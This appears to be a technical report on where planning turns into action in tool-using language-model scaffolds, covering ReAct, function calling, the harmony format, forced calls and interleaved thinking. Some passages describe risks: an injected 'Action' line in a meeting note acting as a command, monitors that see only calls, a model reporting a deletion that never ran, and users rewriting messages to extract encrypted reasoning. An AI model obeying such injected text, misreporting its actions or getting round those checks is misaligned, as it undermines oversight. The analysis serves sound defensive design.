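# Where planning ends and acting begins in tool-using language model scaffolds

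## From generated text to executed action

A tool-using language model agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing files, sending email or making payments, and ordinary software carries them out. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. It is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. It draws a token from that prediction, appends it to its input and repeats the process, as Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich explain in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026).

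The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, does everything else. It is the software around the model that builds its prompts, reads its output, runs its actions and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, states that the model "never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* leaves executing a call to the customer's application. Text therefore becomes an action at some point between the model's output and the changed file or sent email. Scaffolds differ in where they put that point and how clearly they mark it.

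### One cycle of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the duplicate of Tuesday's meeting. The calendar has two entries for the meeting, the original `evt_17` and the copy `evt_18`. The agent has one tool, `delete_event(id)`, which removes the entry with the given identifier.

The cycle begins when the scaffold joins its standing instructions, a description of `delete_event`, the two calendar entries and the user's request into one prompt. This text is the model's context, and the model can draw only on it and on what it learned in training. The model's parameters do not change during use, and nothing from an earlier conversation carries over unless the scaffold adds it to the context.

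The model then generates text, and many current models begin with a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an action or an answer. Here the model might write that both entries have the same title and time, that `evt_18` is the later one, and that `evt_18` should therefore be deleted. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case `delete_event` with the identifier `evt_18`. The model generates the reasoning and the call by the same process, one token at a time.

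Generation has to stop so that the scaffold can take over. A stop sequence is a string or token that triggers the stop. Google's guide to function calling with Gemma 4, a model that developers can download and run themselves, shows the raw output for a question about the weather in Tokyo. The output consists of a marker that opens a call, the name of a weather function, the city, a marker that closes the call, and a marker that opens a tool's response, where the output ends. The weather service should supply what follows. If the model kept generating, it could make up a plausible temperature.

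The parser sorts the output into reasoning, tool calls and answer. It may be part of the scaffold or of the software that serves the model. In Google's demonstration, it is a few lines of code that use a regular expression (a search pattern) to extract the text between the two call markers and split it into a function name and arguments. The scaffold runs the function with those arguments and adds the result, called the observation, to the context for the model to read.

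The cycle then repeats. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the whole loop in under a dozen lines of code. The code queries the model and returns its text if it contains no tool calls. Otherwise it runs each call, appends the results and queries again. Commercial agents have the same core. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes three items produced by one pass in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: the reasoning, the call with its name, arguments and ID, and the tool's output with the same ID. The next prompt is the old prompt, unchanged, with these items added at the end. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls before the model writes a closing message and the loop stops.

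Google's guide also shows the complete token sequence for the Tokyo question, in which the call, the weather service's reply and the final sentence to the user form one continuous string. The model wrote the call and the final sentence, and software inserted the reply between them. Only the markers in the string distinguish the model's text from the inserted reply.

Nothing in a token, then, makes it an action. In the notation of *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, the model's output at step *t* is a token sequence *y*ₜ, and the parser is a function ξ from token sequences to executable commands:

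*a*ₜ = ξ(*y*ₜ)

The action *a*ₜ is whatever ξ returns. With a different ξ, the same tokens may yield another action or none at all.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early design for agents that alternate reasoning with acting, treats a thought as a kind of action that takes place in language. A thought joins the context and so influences what the model writes next, but it doesn't change the environment or return an observation. On this account, a thought differs from other actions in what happens after the model writes the text. If a scaffold passed the sentence "`evt_18` should go" to a program able to act on it, that sentence would be the action.

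### Four moments of an action

It helps to divide an action into four moments.

| Moment | What happens | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model settles on the action | The model settles on deleting `evt_18` |
| Emission | The model writes the action out | The call to `delete_event` appears in the output |
| Dispatch | The scaffold sends the action for execution | The scaffold passes the call to the calendar service |
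| Effect | The world changes | `evt_18` disappears from the calendar |

When all goes well these follow so closely that nobody has a reason to tell them apart. But any two neighbours can separate.

A model can decide on a call before it emits one. In an example from Google's guide, with the model's reasoning switched on, a user in Seoul asks whether the weather is good for running. The model reasons in eight numbered steps. It identifies the weather function as the right tool at the fourth step and settles the city at the fifth, but emits the call only after the eighth. A model may also decide on a call and never emit it. Anthropic's guide lists reaching the token limit among the reasons a response can end, and a calendar agent that reaches it while reasoning may have chosen `evt_18` without ever writing the call. However, the written reasoning shows only roughly when the model decides. Internally,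 the model could have settled on a call before writing any reasoning, or could still be undecided after naming one.

After the model emits text, a parser checks it for tool calls to dispatch. Gemma often writes a call as ordinary text in Python syntax and leaves out the markers, according to a comment in the source code of vllm-mlx, a program for serving models. A strict parser would treat that output as prose, and the call would not run. The vllm-mlx parser has a fallback that recovers such calls so that the host program can dispatch them. In the calendar example, the same line of text would delete a meeting if the parser had this fallback, but would appear on the user's screen as an odd-looking answer if the parser were strict.

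A scaffold can dispatch an action but hold back its effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that places outgoing messages and requests in an "effect outbox" until it has checked the task as a whole. Until then, the agent has made its call but no one outside has received anything. A tool can also run to completion without affecting the real world. In *LEAP* (2026), a method for speeding up agents, a draft model predicts the main model's next actions and the system tries them in a copy of the environment. The system adopts the resulting state only if the main model chooses the same action.

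Delay creates its own risk, because the world can change while an action waits. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) uses the term "proposal-to-commit drift" for a difference between the state in which a system authorised an action and the state in which the action takes effect. For example, while the deletion of `evt_18` waits for approval, a colleague might notice the double entry and remove `evt_17` by hand. The deletion was correct when the agent proposed it, but it would now remove the only remaining entry for Tuesday's meeting.

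### The commit boundary

The commit boundary is the point after which an action the model has written runs without a further check. In most scaffolds this is dispatch, when the parser finds a call and the scaffold runs it. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "commit" in this sense. Its system chooses between an agent's proposed action and an alternative such as a refusal, then commits the chosen action by passing it to the program that executes it. Chen and colleagues place commitment later, when a change becomes durable or visible to others and the runtime can no longer undo it automatically. The two usages conflict less than they seem to, because if a runtime can still withdraw an action after dispatch, the last check comes later than dispatch.

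How much depends on this point is debatable. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents that work with shared data, draws an "execution boundary" between the model's decision to act and the action itself, and calls this the only place where enforcement is possible. Chen and colleagues count five places where existing mechanisms intervene, from defences that act before the model has planned anything to recovery after the damage. They note that an early check can prevent harm but has little to examine, while a late one has more evidence of what the agent did but may come too late to stop it. The first paper's claim is right about instructions in a prompt, which influence what the model writes but cannot block a call once it exists. It fits a system like Cordon less well, because the runtime there can hold back an effect after the agent has made its call.

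The boundary can also be outside the developer's control. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers. Those calls have usually already run by the time they reach the developer's application, so a check there would be too late to stop them.

A commit boundary is explicit when software can recognise it from a token, field or step without interpreting prose. In Anthropic's interface, the response includes a field that gives the reason generation stopped. One value of that field means the model has called a tool, so the application can detect the call from that field alone. The boundary that Google's regular expression detects is also explicit, because the expression matches fixed markers. A boundary is not explicit if software has to search free text for sentences like "I'll remove the second one", since the next model may phrase it differently. Anthropic's guide treats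 extracting a decision from prose with a regular expression as a design error, and recommends making the decision a tool call instead.

The field or marker lets the scaffold detect a call, but whether anything checks the call before it runs is a separate design choice. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a paper on defending agents against attack, divides the harness into one function that constructs the context and another that interprets the output. The second may parse, validate, transform or block a proposed action, or ask the user to confirm it. A scaffold that only parses commits to a call as soon as it recognises one. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, argues from ordinary security practice that this places too much trust in the model, which is an "untrusted code generator" whose output software should validate before executing.

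### Two questions

ReAct, function calling, thinking interleaved with tool calls, and code execution are four scaffold designs that mark the boundary between planning and acting in different ways.

One question is whether an explicit boundary makes an agent easier to monitor. A monitor is a person or a model that reads an agent's output to judge what it is doing. Explicit calls give the monitor a list of what the agent did or is about to do, and a natural place to pause it. But a call may not contain enough information to judge whether it is correct. A call that deletes the original event, `evt_17`, is a mistake if the user wanted the copy deleted, but correct if the user has just written that the copy has the right room and the original should go. Chen and colleagues state the general problem formally. A mechanism *M* has access only to a projection π_M(*H*) of the full history *H* of a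 run. If an acceptable history and an unacceptable one have the same projection, *M* cannot reliably determine which effect to allow. A monitor that reads only calls has this problem whenever the reasons for a call matter. Reading the agent's reasoning as well helps only as far as that reasoning is accurate.

Errors can also occur at the boundary itself. A parser may miss a call, or mistake text that only discusses a call for a real one. A model's reply may state that `evt_18` was deleted when no call ran. A person may approve one action and get the effect of another.

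Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and they support different conclusions. A specification or a parser's source code shows what a program will treat as an action, but not how often models write it in the required form. A controlled experiment can show that changing the format changes behaviour, for the models and tasks tested. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that the same context can produce different outputs from one run to the next and that specific findings about agents are short-lived, so a small comparison on old models deserves limited weight. Researchers who study a model's internal activity often use a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity. A probe can show that information about a coming call is present before any of the call appears, but not, on its own, that the model uses that information. Tests of monitors measure accuracy on misbehaviour that the testers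 planted or knew how to label, which may be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises unprompted. Bug reports and incident reports prove that a fault happens outside the laboratory, but they don't give its rate because people don't report successful runs. Logs can supply a rate, but only for the deployment they come from and the faults they record. Tests of added checks, such as approval steps, measure what a check stops and what burdens it adds in the scenarios tried, but the results may not hold for a user who has already approved hundreds of actions that week.

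## How ReAct and function calling mark an action

A ReAct scaffold finds actions by searching ordinary text for agreed words, such as "Action" at the start of a line. With function calling, the model provider sets a format for calls and delivers each call to the application in a separate field. ReAct, from 2022, is the older design, but it is still a good place to start because function calling does many of the same things where the developer can't see them.

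### Thoughts and actions in ReAct

Yao and colleagues begin with an ordinary agent. At step *t* it has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which lists everything it has observed and done so far, and it chooses its next action *a*ₜ from a set *A*. For the calendar agent, *A* would contain a deletion for each event and a command to finish. ReAct enlarges the set:

*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*

Here *L* is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write, and an action from *L* is a thought. Because a thought brings back no observation, the context grows by the thought alone:

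*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ)

Software can't use the definition alone to decide which set a string belongs to, because `Delete[evt_18]` is as much a piece of language as "the second one should go" is. ReAct uses labels to distinguish actions from other text. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B without training it further. They wrote worked examples by hand and put them in the prompt, with six for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages. Each example is a series of lines labelled Thought 1, Action 1, Observation 1, Thought 2 and so on. The available actions are `search[entity]`, `lookup[string]` and `finish[answer]`. The model continues the pattern, and a parser finds the Action label, reads the command and the bracketed text, and passes them to the matching Wikipedia function.

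The pattern also includes observations, so a model that continues it will write them too. After `search[Colorado orogeny]`, the most likely next line is "Observation 1" followed by text that reads like an encyclopedia entry. A ReAct scaffold therefore uses the Observation label as its stop sequence. If the stop fails, an invented observation enters the context under the same label as a real one, and the model can build on it in later thoughts.

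The labels mark this boundary explicitly, but they are ordinary words, so they can also appear in text that isn't meant as an action. If the calendar agent reads a meeting note that contains the line "Action 2: Delete[evt_17]" and copies it into a thought, a simple parser would treat the line as a command.

The line between thought and action was less clear in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent moves around a simulated house and handles objects. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) reproduces part of the prompt. Every line the model writes there is an act, and a thought is an act that begins with the word "think". The example agent thinks that it needs to find a spray bottle, and the reply is "OK." It then goes to cabinet 1, and the reply lists what is on the cabinet. Both lines are sent to the game as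 commands, distinguished only by their first word, and both get an observation back, though the one for the thought contains no information. This is harmless in a game, but if a scaffold forwarded every line to a real service, a thought would be safe only if the service ignored it.

### What the thoughts contributed

Yao and colleagues measured the value of the thoughts by comparing ReAct with "Act", which used the same examples with the thoughts taken out. They ran both on HotpotQA, Fever (checking claims against Wikipedia), ALFWorld and WebShop (a simulated online store).

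| Test | Act | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact matches | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| Fever, accuracy | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld, success with the best of six prompts | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop, success | 30.1% | 40.0% |

ReAct's gains are small on the question sets and large in the two tasks that need many steps. Reasoning without actions did slightly better than ReAct on HotpotQA, at 29.4%. Combining ReAct with a vote among several reasoning-only answers gave the best results on both question sets, 35.1% and 64.6%.

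Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA runs, half from ReAct and half from reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Bad reasoning about what to do next accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone. These errors included loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. In one ALFWorld game, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent went on to finish a task it had been failing. In this single case, the written thoughts clearly affected what the agent did.

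Verma and colleagues doubted that the thoughts explained ReAct's success in general. They tested four newer models on ALFWorld with edited versions of the worked examples in the prompt. One version put all the thoughts before the first action. Another replaced each thought with a stock phrase with no information about the task. A third showed the agent making mistakes, with no guidance on what to do next. In a fourth, both examples came from a different type of household task than the one the model had to do. The table gives success rates in percent.

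| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Stock phrase as thought | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Mistakes shown, no guidance | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts drives performance, and that the models mostly imitate examples close to the task. The last row strongly supports the claim about imitation. The three OpenAI models did better with the thoughts gathered at the start, while Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse, by about four games out of 60. The conclusion about content doesn't fit Claude 3 Opus well, because its success rate fell by almost half with the stock phrase.

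There are also reasons not to rely on these numbers. The edits changed only the examples, so the models could still write any thoughts during the game. Results on ALFWorld vary widely with the set-up. Yao and colleagues got 78.4% from an earlier GPT-3 model, while Verma and colleagues got 44.7% from GPT-3.5 Instruct on the same number of games. All of these models are several generations old.

They also found that the command following a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model. Someone reading only these models' thoughts would often have expected a step that the game then rejected.

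### Function calling, from schema to dispatch

In function calling, the developer first describes a tool in a schema. The schema contains the tool's name, a plain description of what it does, and a specification of its arguments in JSON Schema, a standard for defining what structured data may contain. The schema for the calendar tool would give the name `delete_event` and one required argument, a string called `id`.

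The provider then turns the schema into text. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the top of the prompt, in a syntax that the model saw in training. Anthropic's *Define tools* prints the template that its service uses, which includes a note to the model that its output "is not expected to be valid XML and is parsed with regular expressions". Function calling therefore still involves pattern matching on text, much as ReAct does, but the provider, who knows how the model writes, maintains the patterns.

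When the model writes a call, the provider's parser extracts it from the text. OpenAI's Responses API returns the call as an item of type `function_call` with a name, arguments and an ID. Anthropic's API returns a block of type `tool_use` with the same three parts and sets the response's stop reason to `tool_use`.

The application is responsible for dispatching calls. OpenAI's sample code, which uses a tool that returns horoscopes, goes through the items in the response, skips any whose type is not `function_call`, and runs the horoscope function if the name matches. There is no further check before the function runs, so in a program built on that sample, the type and name checks are the commit boundary.

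If the developer turns on streaming, an application can receive a tool call while the model is still writing it. The tool's name arrives first, then the arguments in fragments, and a final streaming event contains the complete call. The calendar application could show that the agent is about to delete something while the model is still writing which calendar entry to delete.

The application doesn't act on text outside the call. In an example from Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the reply to a question about San Francisco lists two steps, getting the weather and then getting the time, but contains a call only for the weather. A person reading the reply would expect both steps, but the application acts only on the weather call. A model can also write out an action in a form that no parser picks up, and researchers have since measured how often this happens.

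### What constrained decoding guarantees

A model can get the format of a call wrong by omitting a bracket, inventing an argument or giving a number where the tool needs a string. The older remedy was to validate the output and ask the model again. In an overnight job on 400,000 documents, a failure rate of 0.3% leaves 1,200 for somebody to fix by hand (Microsoft, 2026).

Constrained decoding prevents such errors while the model is writing. Software compiles the schema into a grammar, which determines at every point what may come next. Let *x* be the text so far, *p*(*v* | *x*) the probability that the model gives to token *v*, and *V*(*x*) the set of tokens that the grammar allows. The software removes all other tokens and rescales what is left:

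*p*′(*v* | *x*) = *p*(*v* | *x*) / Σ *p*(*u* | *x*), summed over all *u* in *V*(*x*)

for *v* in *V*(*x*), and zero otherwise. When the model has written the argument name `id` and a colon, for instance, the schema requires a string, so apart from spaces only an opening quotation mark can follow. The model might have preferred a digit, but it has no way to write one there.

OpenAI calls this strict mode. The schema must mark every argument as required and forbid extra ones, so a developer makes an argument optional by allowing an empty value. Outside strict mode, the model tries to follow the schema but isn't guaranteed to. Strict mode doesn't support some features of JSON Schema, and it switches off when a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further) makes several calls in one turn.

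Strict mode guarantees only the form of a call, not that it serves its purpose. A call with `evt_17` satisfies the schema as well as one with `evt_18`. The developer could rule out invented identifiers by restricting the argument to the two existing events, but the original meeting would still be a valid target. Constraints can also make output worse. OpenAI lets developers write their own grammars for some tools, but warns that a model pushed too far from its training data may produce long or repetitive output that is valid in syntax but wrong in meaning.

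Giving the model fewer choices reduces wrong ones. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If a customer has already picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no arguments and the code should supply the order number. Likewise, if the user had clicked on the duplicate meeting, `delete_event` would need no `id` and the model could not delete the wrong entry, though it could still call the tool when it shouldn't.

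### The harmony format

Commercial services mostly hide the raw text of a call, but OpenAI made it public for two models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their format, called harmony. Dedicated tokens in the model's vocabulary mark where a message starts, where its content begins after the header, and where the message ends. ReAct's labels, such as "Action", can also appear in ordinary text like a meeting note. Harmony's tokens avoid this weakness as long as the software encodes incoming text as plain characters.

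The header of each message gives its author and channel. The model uses three channels: analysis for its chain of thought, commentary for function calls, and final for the answer to the user. A header can also name a recipient, such as the function the model calls to get the weather.

In the model card's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first writes a short message on the analysis channel, noting that it needs the weather function. It then writes a second message on the commentary channel. The header of this message names the function as the recipient and declares that the content is JSON, and the content gives the city. The message ends with a special call token instead of the usual end token. The example's input defines a function called `get_current_weather`, but the output addresses `get_weather`. This is probably a slip in the document, though a dispatcher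 that matches names exactly would still reject the call.

OpenAI describes channels as indicating who should see a message, and a message on the commentary channel is not always an action. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, one user told gpt-oss-120b to explain its plan before using any tool. The model produced its reasoning on the analysis channel, then used the commentary channel for both a message telling the user it would call the weather function and the call itself. Only the call has a recipient and ends with the call token, so a monitor that sorted messages by channel alone would not distinguish the two.

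The same user found that the settings file published with the model left the call token, which marks the end of a call, off the list of tokens that end generation. As a result, the model wrote its call correctly but kept generating past it, at which point, in the user's words, it "kind of goes off the rails".

Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, built a scaffold that works with the raw format directly. It reads the tool's name from the recipient, decodes the arguments, runs the tool in an isolated container and adds the result as a new message. A message on the final channel ends the task. The scaffold's list of errors shows where these boundaries can be unclear. A response may contain both a call and a final answer, or neither. It may also contain several calls, a call to an unknown tool, an unknown argument, or a message with no channel. In these cases, the scaffold prompts the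 model again, up to ten times, rather than trying to interpret the output.

Calls to unknown tools were common. In public logs of gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the model called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times although the scaffold had not defined it. Mavrin attributes this to training, where the model had learned to edit files with that tool, and the problem disappeared once Mavrin supplied the tool. In another experiment, Mavrin gave gpt-oss no tool definitions and asked it to explore a code repository. It still called a tool for listing directories 29.4% of the time. So a well-formed call does not show that the tool it names exists.

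The model described its tools less reliably than it called them. When Mavrin asked it to list the tools in one group, it named more than 170 across 160 answers. A `delete_file` tool appeared in 8.8% of the answers but in none of 1,201 trials that recorded actual calls.

With the familiar tools and the native format, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, close to OpenAI's published 60.7%. The larger model had scored only 26% on the public leaderboard with a generic scaffold, compared with a published 62.4%. Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Conversions between formats sometimes fail in practice. One user's forum post, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, describes a raw call that the surrounding software mistook for the final answer.

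In OpenAI's commercial Responses API, a message from the model can carry a field called `phase`, which serves some of the same purpose as harmony's channels. OpenAI's *Compact a response* gives its two values: `commentary` for an interim remark and `final_answer` for the message that closes the task. Calls are separate items, so `phase` doesn't mark actions, but it does mark where the agent stops acting. Developers who use GPT-5.3-Codex or later models have to send the field back with the conversation history, since dropping it can make the model perform worse. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, adds that without it the model may stop early on long tasks. A plausible reason is that the model treats unlabeled interim remarks in the history as finished answers.

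### The calendar example in both formats

In ReAct, the agent that has to remove the duplicate meeting would write a line labelled Thought 1, then a line labelled Action 1, then the label Observation 1, where generation stops. In harmony, it would write one message to itself and another to the calendar function.

| Moment | ReAct | Function calling in harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | At some point up to the end of Thought 1: "Both entries match and `evt_18` is the later one, so I should delete it." | At some point up to the end of a message on the analysis channel with the same words |
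| Emission | The line Action 1, with the text `Delete[evt_18]` | A message on the commentary channel, with `functions.delete_event` as recipient and `{"id": "evt_18"}` as content |
| Dispatch | Generation stops at the Observation label. The parser matches the Action line and the scaffold runs the command | Generation stops at the call token. The application reads the recipient, decodes the content and calls the calendar |
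| Effect | The calendar removes `evt_18`, and the scaffold writes the result after Observation 1 | The calendar removes `evt_18`, and the application returns the result as a message from the tool |

The first row is almost the same in both columns, and both entries are guesses because neither format marks the decision. Function calling makes the second and third rows much easier for software to recognise. It also gives each call an ID, so someone reading the log can match every result to the call that produced it.

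### Several calls at once, and calls cut short

ReAct's format has one action per step, and the model receives the result before it writes the next action. With function calling, a model can put several calls into one response, and OpenAI tells developers to assume that it will. This saves time when the calls are independent, such as weather lookups for two cities.

Making several calls in one response also commits the agent to later actions before it knows how the earlier ones went. Suppose the calendar agent also has an email tool, and in one response it calls tools to delete `evt_18` and to email the participants that the duplicate is gone. The deletion fails because the user lacks permission. An application that works through the calls in order, as OpenAI's sample code does, will send the email anyway. If the model had made one call at a time, it would have seen the error before sending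 the email. Repeated calls are another risk. OpenAI reports that one version of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, sometimes calls the same tool more than once in a response, which is harmless when the tool deletes an event but harmful when it pays a bill.

Developers can turn off parallel calls. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a setting that limits the model to one call per response. Mavrin's scaffold goes further and treats several calls in one response as an error. Limiting the model to single calls requires a separate round trip for every action, which is wasteful if an agent only reads data. A scaffold could reasonably allow parallel calls for reading and require single calls for actions that change something outside the model.

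A response that reaches the token limit can also end in the middle of a call. Anthropic's documentation recommends checking whether the stop reason is `max_tokens` and the last block is an incomplete call, and if so, sending the request again with a higher limit. Constrained decoding doesn't prevent this problem, because it ensures that the tokens written so far fit the schema but can't ensure that the call is finished before the limit.

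A call that is cut off usually fails to decode because its arguments lack a closing bracket. But a parser that repairs broken JSON can turn it into a valid call with the wrong arguments. If the calendar had an event `evt_1` and the model ran out of tokens just before the 8 in `evt_18`, a parser that closed the quotation mark and the bracket would produce a valid instruction to delete the wrong meeting. In Harmony, a cut-off call lacks the call token, but this only protects an application that waits for that token, or checks the stop reason, before it runs anything. Parallel calls also complicate the retry. If the first call in the response was complete and the application has already run it, asking the model again may produce the same call a second time.

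### Forced calls

By default, the model chooses whether to call a tool. Developers can override this with the `tool_choice` setting. In Anthropic's interface, `auto` leaves the choice to the model, `none` prevents calls, `any` requires a call to one of the available tools, and `tool` requires a call to a specific one. OpenAI offers similar options and also lets developers list a subset of tools the model may use.

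To force a tool call, Anthropic's service writes the beginning of the model's reply itself, a technique called prefilling. The model can then only continue the call, with no room to explain its reasons first. Anthropic warned in its 2025 documentation that the model would write no chain of thought before a forced call, even on request. According to its current guide, no "natural language response or explanation" comes first, and forcing a call also skips thinking, the separate block of reasoning that newer models produce, on every model that accepts forced calls. Anthropic says its tests found that this should not reduce performance.

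Forcing a tool call also shifts the decision to act from the model to the developer. A developer who forces `delete_event` has decided, before the model reads the calendar, that the model will request a deletion. The model only chooses which event. If the calendar contains no duplicate, the model can't report that and must name some event or put something useless in the field. A forced call in a log is therefore weak evidence of whether the model judged the action to be right. With `any`, the model still chooses among the tools, and a developer could include one that only reports a problem.

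Developers sometimes add an argument to the schema for the model's reason for the call. The model then gives a reason even when it is forced to make the call, because the reason is part of the call. Anthropic recommends using this argument to ask for a short explanation or the supporting evidence. Asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal. The explanation is useful to a person who has to approve the deletion, but if it comes after the `id` in the call, the model has already written its choice before it explains why.

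Anthropic's newest models no longer accept forced calls. Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject such requests with an error, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 already did. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many models, explains that Fable 5.1 always thinks, and a forced call would skip that step. Some models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, still accept forced calls, but Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Haiku 5.5 thinks first. According to the guide, it does not, while Anthropic's cookbook of code examples advises developers to allow for the possibility.

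For models that don't accept a forced tool call, Anthropic suggests setting `tool_choice` to `auto`, instructing the model in the prompt to use the tool by name, and turning on strict mode so that the arguments match the tool's schema. The model can then reason before it acts, and it can decide that `evt_18` isn't a duplicate and answer without deleting anything.

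## How models that think between tool calls mark an action

Models that reason before their first tool call can often reason again each time a tool returns a result. This resembles ReAct, except that the reasoning comes in its own type of block instead of on a line labelled Thought. A ReAct scaffold also holds thoughts as plain text that the developer can read, edit or delete, but with Anthropic's Claude models, the developer often can't read the reasoning and can never rewrite it.

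### From one thought per turn to several

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, thought before its first tool call and then did not think again until the user's next message. Anthropic's *Extended Thinking with Tool Use*, a notebook of sample code, records a run in which the user asks for the weather in London and the latest technology news. The first response starts with a thinking block that lists both requests, followed by a sentence to the user and a call to the weather tool. After the weather arrives, the second response contains only a call to the news tool, and the third is the answer. The model therefore wrote any reasoning for the news call before it received the weather result.

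That is harmless here because the two calls are independent. When a second call depends on the result of the first, reasoning written at the start can't take that result into account.

The models in Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement of May 2025 could alternate between reasoning and tool use. This feature, interleaved thinking, was in beta, and developers turned it on by adding a header to their requests. Current models use adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each request whether to think and how much. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists interleaving as automatic on every model with that mode. Among older models, Claude Opus 4.6 interleaves only in adaptive mode and Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't interleave at all, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

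Because the model decides when to think, it can still call a tool without reasoning first. In a version of the notebook *Extended thinking with tool use* for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Albert (2025) notes that the model usually does this when asked a plain question about the weather in Paris. The example therefore uses a question about whether to move an outdoor dinner indoors. Claude thinks, calls the weather tool and gets a result of 65°F and rainy. It then thinks again, notes that it has no forecast for the evening, and recommends moving the dinner inside.

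### The blocks within one turn

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows the same task with and without interleaved thinking. A user asks what the revenue is from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. The agent has a calculator and a database.

| Step | Without interleaving | With interleaving |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | Thought that plans both steps, then a call to the calculator | Thought about the multiplication, then a call to the calculator |
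| Result | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Response 2 | Call to the database | Thought that notes the $7,500 and turns to the database, then the call |
| Result | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Response 3 | Answer: $7,500, or 44% above average | Thought that works out the 44%, then the same answer |

The tool calls and the final answer are the same with or without interleaved thinking. Anthropic points out that interleaving changes where thinking blocks appear. A model without it can still chain calls and react to results, but it writes no reasoning between calls.

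The interface labels each tool result as a user message, but the whole exchange counts as a single model turn, which ends only when the model completes its answer. A developer can't switch thinking on or off partway through a turn. If the application tries, Anthropic's service disables thinking for that request without returning an error, so a missing thinking block may result from a settings conflict rather than from the model skipping thinking.

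### Signatures and the rule against editing

The application has to send the thinking blocks back with each tool result, or the model continues without the reasoning that led to its call. Each block's `signature` field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Anthropic's server uses it to check that Claude wrote the block, then decrypts it to rebuild the prompt. Any readable text in the block is for people. If a block arrives with an empty text field and the developer fills it in, the server ignores the added text.

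Anthropic requires developers to return thinking blocks complete, unmodified and in their original order. In the original notebook's test, the application left out the thinking block, and Claude 3.7's interface rejected the request. Sonnet 5.5's interface accepts the omission, as Albert explains, but it still rejects a block with an invalid signature.

Yao and colleagues got a ReAct agent to finish a failing task by editing two of its thoughts. A developer using Claude can't edit the model's thoughts and has to intervene where the format allows it, for example by adding an instruction or returning an error in place of a tool result.

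In 2026 Anthropic tightened the rule. Its developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, describes how each thinking block is tied to everything before it, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message. If the application changes any of these, the thinking blocks that follow fail a check, and the service either rejects the request or drops those blocks. The check covers all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since August 31, 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

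The rule is meant to stop distillation, meaning training another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains that some users had found that rewriting earlier messages could lead Claude to reveal its encrypted reasoning. The rule also affects ordinary scaffolds that shorten old messages or change the available tools during a task, and Anthropic offers separate features for those cases.

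Developers cannot search encrypted reasoning for material they need to remove from a conversation. If a password appears in a tool result and the developer deletes it from the history, a later thinking block may still repeat it. Anthropic therefore tells developers who remove secrets or injected text to also remove every thinking block after the point where the material first appeared.

Reasoning can also disappear when an application changes models. For instance, Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks, so the service drops them from that request without returning an error. Opus 5.5 then receives Fable 5.1's calls and their results, but not the reasoning behind the calls.

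### Old reasoning, and an open-weight comparison

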